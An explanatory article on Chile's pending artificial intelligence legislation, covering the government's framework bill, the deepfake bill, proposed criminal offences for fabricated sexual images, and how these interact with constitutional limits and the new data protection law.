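# Chile's other artificial intelligence bills: deepfakes, sexual images, elections, work and education

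## How do members of Congress legislate on AI, and what is the government bill beside which they do it?

Chile has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its National Congress has been discussing one since 2023, and the government introduced the main bill in May 2024. Deputies and senators have also introduced their own bills on particular uses of AI: imitations of a person's face or voice, sexual images, fraud, disinformation in elections, and AI at work and in schools. These bills take the form they do partly because the constitution limits what members of Congress may propose, and partly because the government's bill contains little on some of the uses that worry members most.

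### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The word joins "fake" to "deep learning", which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In *Deepfakes, inteligencia artificial generativa y derecho a la integridad digital*, the lawyer Diez Ringele (2026) describes the main types, which put one person's face on another's body, clone a voice, or make the lips in a real video match new words. He also counts text that imitates a person's way of writing, which is a looser use of the term.

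One common way to swap faces uses an encoder network and two decoder networks. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a compact description of its features, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from such a description. If a frame showing person A goes through the encoder and then through person B's decoder, the result is B's face with A's expression. Diez Ringele reports that this method needs hundreds or thousands of pictures of the subject to be convincing, though newer tools need far fewer.

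Deepfake detectors look for odd blinking, wrong reflections or the statistical traces that a generator leaves in an image. They are less reliable on compressed video and on kinds of manipulation that were absent from their training data, which matters for any law that requires platforms to find deepfakes themselves.

The Chilean deepfake bill (boletín 17.795-19) deals only with imitations of people. The European Union's AI Act, the model for Chile's government bill, also covers imitations of objects, places and events, provided that the content would falsely appear authentic. A convincing fake video of a polling station on fire, with nobody recognisable in it, would therefore be a deepfake under the European rule.

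### From motion to law

A Chilean bill begins either as a message (*mensaje*) from the President or as a motion (*moción*) from members of Congress. Up to ten deputies or five senators can sign a motion. Congress gives every bill a boletín number, whose suffix shows the subject, such as 07 for constitutional and criminal law or 19 for science and technology.

The chamber where a bill starts sends it to a committee, which hears witnesses and writes a report. For example, the official history of one law that began as a Senate motion opens with the motion, followed by a report from the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024). That committee now has the government's AI bill.

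The full chamber then votes on the bill "in general", which means on whether to legislate on the matter. If it agrees, members and the President can propose amendments (*indicaciones*), the committee considers them and writes a second report, and the chamber votes "in particular", article by article. The Chamber of Deputies approved the deepfake bill in general with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). A deputy who voted for the bill in July can still oppose many of its articles later.

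The bill then goes to the other chamber for its second constitutional stage (*trámite*), which repeats the same steps. If the second chamber changes the text, the first votes on the changes, and if it rejects them, a joint committee of deputies and senators tries to write a version that both can pass. The President then signs the bill or sends it back with objections. Bills that affect the organisation or powers of the courts also need an opinion from the Supreme Court. The Chamber sent the Court the government's AI bill on 8 May 2024, and the reply, Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), is dated 21 June.

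The President also has strong control over the timetable, because only the President can attach an urgency to a bill, including one that members introduced. An urgency gives a chamber 30 days ("simple"), 15 days ("suma") or six days ("immediate discussion") to deal with the bill. A March list of bills for the Senate floor (Senado, 2026) includes several with "suma" urgency awaiting their detailed vote ("in particular"), among them one on technology transfer that had already needed a second report and then a new second report. A bill survives a missed deadline, and governments often renew an urgency. But a motion without one competes for committee time against bills that have it, and if nobody takes it up for long enough, it is archived. The chamber can take an archived motion out again, though in practice many go no further.

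Article 65 of the constitution is the other limit, and probably the more important one for the bills' content. It reserves to the President bills on the state's finances, taxes, new public bodies or paid public posts, and the functions of existing public bodies. It also reserves social security, the private-sector minimum wage and collective bargaining procedures, which narrows what a motion can do about AI at work. Congress may not begin to process a motion on a reserved subject, and the same restriction applies to members' amendments.

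A deputy worried about AI therefore cannot set up a regulator, pay for inspectors or give an existing agency the job of checking algorithms. She can propose a new crime, because the prosecutors and courts that would apply it already exist. She can also propose a right that its holder defends in court, or a duty for a platform or an employer. None of these needs new public spending, at least on paper. Article 65 rules out most of the alternatives, which partly explains why so many motions on AI take these forms. A new crime is also easy to explain to voters.

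The limit is not strictly enforced. The first general AI bill, boletín 15.869-19, was a motion that a group of deputies introduced on 24 April 2023. According to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023), it would have created a National Artificial Intelligence Commission under the science ministry, with powers to regulate and inspect. On a plain reading of Article 65, only the President can propose such a body, but the Chamber's science committee still worked on the motion through 2023.

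### The government's framework bill

President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress its own general AI bill, boletín 16.821-19, on 7 May 2024. Its explanatory text, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), cites the committee's work on the 2023 motion as part of the background. Congress merged the two bills and has since handled them as one text.

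*Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critical study from the Universidad Católica, reports that the government's bill had the backing of 11 ministries and shrank from 32 permanent articles to 18 by the time it reached the Senate. Along the way, the government amended the bill five times, and the Chamber's committee heard more than 35 people and organisations. The cuts included a technical advisory council on AI. The government had wanted small companies to take part in it, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024).

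The government bill follows the structure of the European act. It sorts uses of AI into four levels by how much harm they can do, and the greater the potential harm, the more it requires of whoever develops or uses the AI.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill bans these uses. They include social scoring, manipulation of behaviour that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition of people in public places.
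- **High risk.** These uses are legal but carry the heaviest obligations.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty here is transparency. In the 2024 text, people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.
- **No evident risk.** The lightest rules apply.

Fines can reach 20,000 UTM, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). The UTM (*unidad tributaria mensual*) is a unit of account that Chile uses for taxes and fines and adjusts every month for inflation. It was worth 72,802 pesos in early December 2026, so the highest fine would be about 1.46 billion pesos, or 1.4 million US dollars.

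The bill is weak on synthetic content. Diez Ringele found that its articles neither use the word "deepfake" nor define an equivalent term, such as synthetic content or digital impersonation. He also found no general duty to label AI-generated content, which the European act has. The government knew of such rules when it wrote the bill, because the message describes China's labelling requirement in its survey of foreign law.

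In his reading, the bill covers some deepfakes indirectly. A sexual deepfake without consent, or an especially harmful impersonation, could count as an unacceptable risk because it harms a person's honour, integrity or sexual development. A parody might fall under limited risk, but the duty there is to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, and someone watching a fake video is not interacting with one. He places many deepfakes between these two categories, where the answer depends on the case. These include political deepfakes, as well as informative and satirical ones that do not amount to an unacceptable risk.

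In 2024 the government was more confident, presenting the bill as one that bans sexual deepfakes exploiting minors. The message gives this some support, since it says that AI systems can harm people's honour, integrity and free sexual development, particularly children's, and places this among the uses whose risks are too great for the law to accept. The two accounts are therefore compatible on sexual deepfakes of minors, but they differ in how much a victim could rely on the ban, because someone would first have to decide that the particular system belongs in the banned category. It is harder to argue that the bill bans sexual deepfakes of adults, and harder still to argue that it bans most other deepfakes.

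Diez Ringele cites an Article 28, so he was evidently working from the 32-article text of 2024, not the version in the Senate. (He also swaps two digits in the bill's number, giving it as 16.281-19.) The Chamber's cuts could have changed some details, but CNN Chile's summary of the Senate version doesn't mention a rule on synthetic content either.

The government bill seems to have no specific rule for elections. The European act treats systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, but neither the message's list of dangerous uses nor the summary of the Senate's text includes them. The ban would apply to a faked speech by a candidate only if it qualified as harmful manipulation.

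Employment and education get more attention. CNN Chile lists both among the fields with strict limits and heavier obligations, along with health and public order. The message also singles out systems that assess people's emotions in workplaces and schools, because they make mistakes and could be used to coerce people. It is less clear how much of that concern reached the bill's articles, since Amunátegui and colleagues point out that the bill defines "emotion recognition system" and then never mentions it again.

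Their larger objection is to a framework law itself. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose dangers come from the setting in which people use it, so a framework law for AI makes about as much sense as one for electricity. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while the same technology in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would rather amend existing laws where there are gaps and let each sector's regulator deal with AI in its own field. Members of Congress are doing something close to the first with their motions, but Article 65 limits the second, because a motion cannot give a regulator new functions. The framework bill can, because the President backs it, although according to the same study it gives the Personal Data Protection Agency wide new powers without a clear increase in its budget.

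### A new government and a new text

José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, announced at the end of August that it would replace the whole text of Boric's bill through a substitute amendment. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruent", and the new version was to draw on the United States and Singapore instead of Europe, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). By October the government planned to drop the risk categories, as Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported. Experts interviewed in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) warned that the difficulty would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

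The amendment was announced as days away but took three months. Objections within the government probably caused part of the delay. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) describes technical, legal and fiscal objections to the minister's draft from the finance ministry, the President's advisers and Segpres, the ministry that manages the government's bills in Congress. Critics objected to the cost of one proposal, which would have let technology firms write off 100% of their investment at once for tax purposes.

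Around the start of November, the Senate committee stopped waiting for the amendment and voted unanimously to approve the existing bill in general, which left it ready for the Senate floor. The committee also set 4 December as a provisional deadline for amendments.

This time the government filed the substitute amendment as promised, on Friday 4 December, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026). The new text is an enabling law under which people and companies could develop and use AI without prior authorisation. Much of it concerns the state. It leaves penalties to general law and sector-specific laws. The tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are left for Congress to debate. It is unclear whether the full Senate has yet voted on the bill in general. Until Congress approves the amendment, the text with four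 risk levels remains the one under discussion.

If the substitute passes in this form, the motions will matter more than they do now, because the framework law would rely on other laws for its penalties, and those laws would need provisions on AI.

### How many AI bills are there?

The number of bills depends on the counting rule. Diez Ringele lists three relevant to deepfakes: the framework bill, the deepfake bill and a 2024 bill on intimate images (17.307-07). Amunátegui and colleagues, who searched for AI-related bills in general, add one on technology transfer (16.686-19) and one on a national data management system (17.590-05). With the 2023 motion, that makes six boletín numbers. Counting merged bills once reduces the total to five, or to three if the technology transfer and data bills, which are not mainly about AI, are also left out.

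The total is certainly higher than three, because neither list is meant to cover the bills on fraud, elections, work or education. A complete count would need a rule on whether to include archived bills and would have to exclude the mock bills from the Senate's sessions for school students, which have realistic boletín numbers and are easy to mistake for real bills.

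## What would the deepfake bill do, and what is wrong with it?

Deputy Gael Yeomans, of the left-wing Frente Amplio, is the main promoter of the deepfake bill, according to Cooperativa's *Multas por difundir deepfakes creados con IA llegarían a $716 millones* (2026). The bill entered the Chamber on 21 August 2025. Its 12 articles create a new right, ban most imitations that infringe it, and set up a removal procedure and a system of fines. Almost nobody in the Chamber opposes the idea, but several of the articles need revision.

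### The original text

Article 4 would give everyone the exclusive right to authorise AI reproductions of their image, body or voice. Unauthorised use of this kind would infringe the person's "digital integrity", a right that Chilean law does not yet recognise.

Diez Ringele connects the term "digital integrity" with Vardanyan, Stehlík and Kocharyan, who argued in 2022 that data protection law treats personal data as something to trade, and so protects the data better than the person. They proposed a right to digital integrity as an extension of personal integrity. Strasbourg's city council used the term quite differently in a motion it passed in December 2024, which is largely about keeping public services open to people who can't or won't use them online. Chile's version is much narrower. It resembles an ordinary right to one's own image, extended to the body and voice but limited to AI.

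Consent must be prior, express, informed and verifiable, and the person can withdraw it at any time. An actor's general release for a photo shoot would probably not be enough, because the consent must cover the use of AI. If an actor withdraws consent, a studio that has paid for the actor's digital double might lose the right to use it halfway through production. The definition of consent does not specify what happens to a film already on sale.

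Article 5 bans generating, spreading or storing a realistic imitation without consent. The ban on storage is so broad that it could cover researchers who need collections of deepfakes to train detectors.

The law would protect Chileans and foreigners, living or dead, and would apply to any platform whose content is accessible from Chile, which includes most of the internet. But it would cover only pictures and sound. Diez Ringele points out that it would not protect names, generic gestures, ways of thinking or characters merely inspired by someone, nor honour and reputation as interests in their own right. Victims would have to rely on the constitution or other laws for those.

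Article 6 makes an exception for satire, criticism and information, provided that the content is manifestly unreal and causes neither disinformation nor serious harm. Requiring the content to be manifestly unreal is odd, because the ban applies only to realistic imitations and so wouldn't cover a crude cartoon of a minister anyway. The exception is needed for realistic imitations that viewers understand as jokes, such as a convincing video of the minister singing about his own tax reform. Whether that video is "manifestly unreal" depends on whether a judge considers the quality of the picture or the content of the song.

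Article 8 requires consent for realistic imitations of artists and public figures that have no informative or critical purpose. Article 5 already requires consent from everyone, so Article 8 adds little unless one reads it as permission to imitate public figures realistically for news or criticism. That reading would help satirists, but it conflicts with Article 6.

Protection lasts for 50 years after death, during which the heirs or representatives decide whether to consent. A Danish proposal from 2025 has the same term. The heirs' right seems to have stayed in the bill through committee, since Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026) still describes it.

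The remaining provisions concern enforcement. Platforms must remove unauthorised content within 72 hours of notice from the person affected or their representative, and failing to do so is a serious infringement. The bill defines a platform as any service that hosts, indexes or disseminates content from third parties. This covers social networks, search engines and, on a plain reading, private messaging services, many of which can't see what their users send.

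Article 10 provides for fines of 100 to 1,000 UTM (7.2 to 71.6 million pesos at the July 2026 value), compensation for financial and moral damage, and forced removal of the content. Under Article 11, a court can also order content removed or blocked while a case is running.

### A cloned voice, from notice to fine

Suppose that a mattress company clones an actress's voice from her old radio recordings and uses the clone in an online advertisement. She hears it on a Monday morning and notifies the video platform at ten o'clock, which gives the platform until ten on Thursday.

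The platform asks the company for an explanation, and the company sends a contract that she signed in 2019. The contract covers radio advertisements and doesn't mention AI, so it probably doesn't count as consent under the bill. But the platform has to work this out within three days. It risks a fine if it wrongly leaves the advertisement up, and Article 9 has no penalty for wrongly taking it down, so the platform will probably remove it.

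If it doesn't, the actress can sue the company and ask the court to block the advertisement in the meantime. She can claim the fee she would have earned, plus compensation for distress. The fine is separate and goes to the state. If she usually charges 10 million pesos for a campaign, the lowest fine in the original text would be less than her fee, which was a good reason to raise the fine.

The last step, the penalty, is the least clear. Article 9 calls for an administrative penalty, but neither it nor Article 10 names the authority that would impose it. Article 65 of the constitution prevents deputies from giving that job to an existing agency in a motion. The President could solve the problem with an amendment. Otherwise the courts would have to impose the fines, and the bill would need to describe the procedure.

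The case would also go differently if the advertiser were a criminal. T13's *Más de $700 millones* (2026) presents the bill as a response to scams that use imitations of real faces and voices. A fraudster behind an anonymous account abroad is unlikely to pay a fine, so the victim would get little from this bill beyond the removal. Article 10 still allows prosecution for fraud or impersonation under other laws.

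### Committee, floor and committee again

The Chamber's science committee approved the bill in general, probably in January 2026. According to a CNN Chile report that TVR reprinted, the committee heard support from the authors' rights society SCD and the actors' organisation Chileactores. Sebastián Valenzuela, a lawyer for the record and video producers' association, wanted mechanisms to detect unauthorised imitations as well as remove them. Requiring detection would go well beyond Article 9, which requires a platform to act only after notice, and would depend on unreliable detectors. All three organisations represent people who earn money from faces, voices or recordings, so their support is little evidence of how the bill would work for a schoolgirl or a political cartoonist.

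On 7 June, BioBioChile reported in a headline that the bill was going to the floor amid divided opinions. The full Chamber approved it in general on 22 July. CNN Chile's *Con multas de hasta $716 millones* gives the result as 129 in favour, 2 against and 5 abstentions, while Cooperativa reported 128 in favour. A few days later, *Proyecto de ley para proteger la identidad digital de las personas* (Zecchetto, 2026) described a consensus on the bill, but with challenges ahead. On 24 August, Inversor Latam reported that the Chamber had approved the bill, probably referring to the July vote.

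Deputies from several parties supported the bill. Irací Hassler, a Communist, told the Chamber that girls, teenagers and women are the main victims of digital violence. Priscilla Castillo, a Christian Democrat, said a false image can quickly destroy a life. The bill then went back to the science committee, which has to deal with the deputies' amendments before the detailed vote. That is the last reported step, so the bill is still in its first constitutional stage.

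The text that reached the floor raised the fines to between 5,000 and 10,000 UTM, or about 358 to 716 million pesos. The new minimum is five times the old maximum. Even the lowest fine would be far more than the mattress company would pay an actress.

The minimum fine will probably cause more trouble than the maximum, because it leaves little room to make the penalty proportionate. Diez Ringele had already criticised the original range because it took no account of the offender's means, the seriousness of the case or the profit made. Those criteria matter much more when the lowest fine is 358 million pesos. If the range applies to everyone, a 19-year-old who posts a fake clip of a neighbour would face a debt that most Chileans could never pay, and a judge may prefer to find no infringement at all. The same amount would be trivial for a multinational platform. Under the European Union's Digital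 Services Act, which regulates online platforms, fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of 10 billion dollars could be fined 600 million dollars in Europe, but less than one million in Chile.

Diez Ringele has two smaller complaints about Article 10. It lists compensation as a sanction, although compensation is meant to repair damage, not to punish, and it mentions forced removal, which Article 11 also covers. The committee can fix both with minor rewording.

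### Satire

Diez Ringele's most serious objection concerns political speech. The original definitions exempt a parody only if it is "clearly identifiable" as one and does not cause serious harm or disinformation. He argues that nobody making a satirical video can know in advance how a court will apply these tests, so the rational choice is not to make it. He adds that courts elsewhere have struck down deepfake laws with similar exceptions. In 2024, for example, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

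American courts protect political speech unusually strongly, so a Chilean court might well accept a law that a Californian one would not. There is also a reasonable case for the two conditions. Without the first, anyone could excuse a fake confession by adding the word "parody" in small print. Courts already apply open standards such as "serious harm" in other areas of law, and their rulings gradually clarify them.

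But that process takes years, and the first few satirists would suffer in the meantime. Harm is also a poor test for satire of politicians, because a good joke about a minister is often meant to damage the minister's standing. The July version may be worse on this point. According to CNN Chile's summary, the exemption applies if the content neither misleads nor causes harm, so even minor harm would rule it out. The summary may be imprecise, but if it is accurate, the exemption has become narrower while the minimum fine has risen fiftyfold.

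A better rule would depend on whether a reasonable viewer would take the imitation for a real recording, and would leave damage to reputation to the law on insult and slander. The person who made the imitation of the singing minister could then protect himself with a visible label.

Diez Ringele's wider complaint about the definitions is also fair. "Realistic digital imitation" and "manipulated content" overlap, only the first definition mentions AI, and the bill doesn't define AI. A victim is unlikely to care which software produced the fake, so this is less of a problem than it sounds, but a defendant could use it to argue that conventional editing falls outside the law.

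### Who decides what comes down?

Another concern in the Chamber's debate was that the bill lets platforms decide what to remove, which could harm freedom of expression and the development of technology. In a case like the mattress advertisement, a platform would have 72 hours to judge consent, realism and satire, and would risk a penalty only for leaving up something it should have removed.

Supporters can reply that courts are too slow. A fake can reach most of its audience in a day, and few victims can afford a lawyer at such short notice. This is a strong argument for a quick procedure, but a weaker one for a procedure without safeguards. Chile's copyright law is more cautious. Since a 2010 reform, it has generally required internet providers to remove infringing material only after a court order, not whenever a rights holder complains. It would be strange if a politician could get an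 embarrassing video removed with an email when a record company needs a court order to take down a pirated song.

Another model is the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's content. All but small platforms must also run an internal complaints system. The original Article 9 of the Chilean bill requires neither, but deputies could add both without the President's help.

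Diez Ringele emphasises a different part of the European act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. One measure it lists is to mark realistic synthetic content clearly and let users flag it. He prefers this approach because a lawful deepfake can stay online while viewers learn that it is fake. He probably overstates how firm the duty is, since under the act a platform's measures *may* include labelling. Labels also do little for someone whose voice is faked to sell mattresses, or whose face appears in a sexual video. They are most useful for political and satirical material, which is also where Article 9 is weakest.

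He compares the bill with the Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025 that gives platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove material. He sees no good reason for Chile to allow 72, since most of the damage happens in the first hours.

However, the comparison is weaker than he suggests. He describes the American act as also covering deepfakes that are not intimate, but its definition of a "digital forgery" is limited to intimate images, which a moderator can usually recognise at a glance. The Chilean bill covers every realistic imitation, including advertisements and political videos where consent or satire may be in dispute, so moderators would have more to decide. Two deadlines would make sense, with 48 hours or less for sexual images and a longer period, with a right of reply, for the rest. The American act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical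 copies. For many victims, that would help more than a deadline one day shorter, because otherwise they have to report each copy.

### Selling the tools

The bill's stated purpose is to protect people against the non-consensual "use" of AI. Diez Ringele argues that this wording leaves a gap, because European law distinguishes between using a system, placing it on the market and putting it into service. A company could sell a program designed to clone voices without permission and not break this law, as long as only its customers made the clones.

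One reply is that most of these tools have lawful uses. The same program can restore a patient's lost voice or dub a film with the actor's agreement, and a ban on selling it would stop those uses too. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because Article 5 bans *generating* imitations. If a website produces a fake on its own computers at a customer's request, a court could find that the website generated it. That argument is much harder to make against someone who publishes software for others to download and run.

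So there is a gap for downloadable software, and it matters most for tools with hardly any lawful purpose, such as apps that undress people in photographs. A narrow ban on offering those tools would be easier to defend than a general rule on marketing AI, which fits better in the framework bill.

### Does data protection law already cover this?

Chile's new data protection law, number 21.719, makes some of the deepfake bill look unnecessary. The law was published on 13 December 2024, and its main provisions were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, the first day of the 24th month after publication. Unless Congress has postponed them, they have been in force for a few days.

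A person's face and voice are personal data if they identify the person. The law also treats biometric data as sensitive. Anyone who uses it must get the person's express consent and tell them about the system, the purpose, how long the use will last and how they can exercise their rights. Diez Ringele doesn't think these rules give Chile adequate indirect tools against deepfakes, though he acknowledges that one could argue they do.

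The argument is quite strong in the mattress company's case. The company took recordings of an identifiable woman and processed them for profit without her permission. She could complain to the new Personal Data Protection Agency. Unlike the unnamed authority in the deepfake bill, the agency has a legal basis and the power to impose fines. These can reach 20,000 UTM, twice the maximum in the deepfake bill.

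The law, though, defines biometric data as the product of specific technical processing that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. Voice cloning extracts the characteristics of a voice to reproduce it, not to identify the speaker, so the company could argue that the stricter rules don't apply. The law also excludes individuals' use of data in their personal activities, which might protect a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate, at least until he publishes it.

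Compensation is also difficult to get. According to Diez Ringele's summary of a 2025 article by Jabbaz Rosenbaum, a sanction must come first, and it can be hard to find out who is responsible. A victim can also file a *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action that can stop a violation of privacy or honour but doesn't provide full compensation.

The largest difference is in how content gets removed. The data protection law is designed for organisations that hold data about people, and has nothing like the bill's 72-hour deadline for a platform that hosts someone else's fake. The deputies could shorten the bill by leaving much of the commercial misuse to the Agency and concentrating on removal, safeguards for satire, and the individuals whom data protection law doesn't cover.

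## How would Congress punish AI-made sexual images and AI-assisted fraud?

Some bills would amend Chile's Criminal Code to cover fabricated sexual images. Secretly filming a person undressed is already a crime, but turning a holiday photograph into a realistic nude may not be, because the code's articles on intimate images are worded for images taken with a camera. Other bills would add AI to the code's rules on fraud, where existing law leaves much less uncovered.

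### Images that nobody took

Whether Article 161-A or Article 161-C applies to an image depends on where it was captured. Article 161-A sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for recording private conversations, or capturing private images or events, in a private place without permission. Article 161-C, which dates from a 2019 law on sexual harassment in public spaces, covers pictures of a person's genitals or other intimate parts taken in a public place, for a sexual purpose and without consent. Both articles also punish spreading the material, with a heavier penalty for a person who both obtains and spreads it.

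Jabbaz Rosenbaum (2025), in *Deepfakes íntimos no consentidos*, argues that Article 161-C can't easily extend to deepfakes, because the article requires a real capture, which a generated nude lacks. The same reasoning applies to the rule on images in Article 161-A. A criminal court can't fill the gap by analogy, because the constitution allows punishment only for conduct that a law expressly describes.

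Law 21.675, the 2024 law on violence against women, came closer to covering fakes. It added Article 161-D, which punishes anyone who shows a "record" (*registro*) of a sexual act or intimate images without express authorisation, however they obtained the record. Sending or publishing it carries a heavier penalty. The article helps a woman who let a partner film her but never agreed to publication. Guzmán Letelier (2024) argued for a specific offence because of this problem.

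Whether Article 161-D covers a deepfake depends on the word "record". Jabbaz Rosenbaum finds the word ambiguous, but in her conclusions she treats the article as requiring a real recording. A prosecutor could argue that a video file is a record in the ordinary sense, and that the article applies to records that *represent* a sexual act, whether or not the act took place. This argument is reasonable, but a victim would have to wait for a court to accept it. Congress could settle the question in one sentence by defining "record" to include generated and altered material.

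Law 21.675 also lists forms of violence against women. The list omits digital violence but isn't exhaustive, and Jabbaz Rosenbaum suggests that intimate deepfakes could count as "symbolic violence", which the law defines as messages or images meant to normalise stereotypes or the subordination of women. Deepfakes fit this definition awkwardly, because a boy who fakes a nude of a classmate rarely has that aim. Classifying them this way wouldn't create a crime in any case.

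### The Santiago school case

In the best-known Chilean case, pupils at a Santiago school made and shared fake nude pictures of female schoolmates. A group of parents filed a *recurso de protección* against the school because they thought it had failed to follow its own disciplinary rules. On 9 May 2024 the Santiago Court of Appeals ruled in their favour. It found that the girls suffered psychological harm because the pupils responsible stayed at the school. It also found discrimination, because the school would have applied the proper penalty for equally serious misconduct against other victims. According to Jabbaz Rosenbaum, the school had to expel the pupils responsible.

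The parents' action concerned the school's failure to respond, and no court order stopped anyone from making or sharing the images. The girls also received no compensation, and would have to bring a civil claim to get it. Jabbaz Rosenbaum thinks the ordinary rules of civil liability would be enough for such a claim, since the school knew who had made the images and anyone could foresee the harm. The girls might also be able to sue the adults responsible for the pupils.

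Prosecutors were investigating a complaint by late May, but they could not have used Article 161-D. Law 21.675 took effect in June 2024, after the pupils had shared the pictures, and a new offence doesn't apply to earlier conduct. The case is therefore good evidence of the gap in Articles 161-A and 161-C, but it can't show how well Article 161-D works.

It also shows that any new crime would have a limited effect on minors. Chilean law does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, and those aged 14 to 17 go through a separate juvenile system with lighter penalties. If the offenders are 13, school discipline and a civil claim against their parents matter more than any new offense in the criminal code.

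### Images of minors

When the person depicted is under 18, prosecutors have more options. Jabbaz Rosenbaum considers charges of insult, child pornography and degrading treatment of a minor, and finds serious difficulties with all of them.

She may be too pessimistic about child pornography. Since 2011 the code's definition has included any representation of minors that uses their voice or image for primarily sexual purposes. A fake nude built on a girl's real face fits those words quite well. But the offence concerns material made by "using" minors, and a defendant could argue that he used a photograph and not the girl. Congress reworked this part of the code in late 2022, when public image generators were only a few months old. The bill it passed, the subject of Cámara de Diputados' *Oficio N° 17.935* (2022), contained new provisions on sexual exploitation and pornographic material.

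Henríquez Galindo (2024), in *Deepfakes e interés superior de niños, niñas y adolescentes en Chile*, uses Article 7 of law 21.430, on the child's best interests, to analyse altered pictures of children. That principle can guide a judge or head teacher choosing between measures, but a court may not convict someone on the basis of it if no law makes the act an offence.

### The Senate bill and its older rival

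Boletín 17.307-07, which deals directly with generated images, entered the Senate on 17 December 2024, and Diez Ringele still listed it as in progress in May 2026. According to Diez Ringele, it would amend Articles 161-A and 161-C to punish generating private or intimate material, with AI or otherwise, alongside capturing it and spreading it without consent. The heavier penalty for someone who both obtains and spreads the material would also apply to fakes. It could become the usual penalty for them, because the person who makes a fake often also publishes it, while real images may be filmed by one person and published by another.

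Amending Article 161-A would also broaden Article 161-B, which punishes people who use the acts in 161-A to demand money or force someone to do something. If those acts included generating an image, blackmail with a fake nude would fall under 161-B too.

But the two articles are poorly suited to fabricated images, because they depend on location and a fake nude shows an event that never took place. If a man makes one on his phone on a bus, it is unclear whether Article 161-A, on private places, or Article 161-C, on public places, should apply. The basic offence in Article 161-C carries at most 540 days in prison, compared with five years in Article 161-A. The bill needs either a separate paragraph for generated images or a rule that location is irrelevant to them.

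The bill also seems broader than its purpose requires. Article 161-A protects private communications and documents as well as images, and according to Diez Ringele's summary, the bill would punish generating those too. A comedian who used AI to fake a phone call between two ministers could face a criminal charge. Limiting the new wording to sexual and intimate images would be safer.

An older bill on digital violence, boletín 13.928-07, dates from December 2020 and has got further. According to Jabbaz Rosenbaum, it was in its second constitutional stage in late 2025, and the Senate's committee on women had taken it up again that June. Showing, sending or publishing intimate material without consent would carry 61 to 540 days in prison and a fine of up to 20 UTM, about 1.5 million pesos. So would persistent online harassment that seriously disturbs someone's private life. The bill also covers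 publishing personal data that reveal where a victim can be found. Penalties would rise if the victim is under 14 or is the offender's relative or partner, or if the offender hides behind anonymity, impersonates someone or wants to extort something.

The digital violence bill does not expressly mention fabricated images, so it could reproduce the uncertainty over "record" in Article 161-D. Australia's 2024 federal offence avoids this problem by covering sexual material whether it is unaltered or has been created or altered with technology. Adding a similar sentence to the digital violence bill, which is older and has already passed one chamber, would achieve most of what boletín 17.307-07 aims to do.

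Magliona (2025), in *Deepfakes en Chile*, calls the pending bills fragmented and inconsistent, and proposes a separate crime of manipulating someone's digital identity. A single offence would be tidier, but it would have to cover sexual images, fake advertisements and political clips, which do different kinds of harm and need different exceptions. Political fakes, for example, need a generous exception for satire, which sexual fakes hardly need.

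### Making or only spreading?

Publishing a fake sexual image without consent should almost certainly be a crime, but it is harder to decide whether to punish someone who makes one and shows it to nobody.

Chilean law already punishes secret filming even if the person never shares the film, so it might seem odd to treat an unshared fake more leniently. Files also leak, and a woman who learns that a colleague has made fake sexual images of her has good reason to be distressed even if he hasn't sent them to anyone. But secret filming intrudes on something that really happened in private, whereas an unshared fake reveals nothing about the person. Police could also usually find the image only by searching someone's phone or computer, and in schools many of the suspects would be teenagers.

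Foreign laws differ on this point. The Australian state of Victoria has separate offences for producing an intimate image, distributing it and threatening to distribute it. Jabbaz Rosenbaum writes that Australian federal law punishes both production and distribution, but the basic offence is transmitting the material, which carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made it. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to punish sexual fakes only when someone makes them accessible to the public.

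The federal Australian approach would probably suit Chile better than a general ban on creation. It punishes people who publish an image more severely if they also made it, but does not require prosecutors to look for images that were never shared. Images of minors are the exception, because possessing child pornography is already a crime.

### Consent or intent to harm?

Diez Ringele thinks boletín 17.307-07 seems to follow a Spanish proposal for a new Article 173 bis, but the resemblance is limited. The Spanish text would punish spreading sexual or seriously degrading deepfakes without consent only if the person spreading them also meant to harm the victim's moral integrity. The Chilean bill, as he summarises it, has no such condition and punishes generating deepfakes as well as spreading them.

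Requiring intent to harm protects people who act thoughtlessly, but it also gives the typical offender a defence. A pupil can claim that the picture was a joke, and the owner of a pornographic site can claim that he only wanted advertising revenue, although the harm to the victim is the same. Under the US Take It Down Act, prosecutors in cases involving fakes of adults can show either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it.

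Lack of consent is the better test. It would not make every careless user a criminal, because Chilean criminal law normally requires intention unless a statute provides otherwise. Someone who forwards a clip honestly believing that it shows a willing actor has a defence. The existing Article 161-C requires a sexual purpose, but many school deepfakes are meant to humiliate, so the Senate bill should not repeat that requirement.

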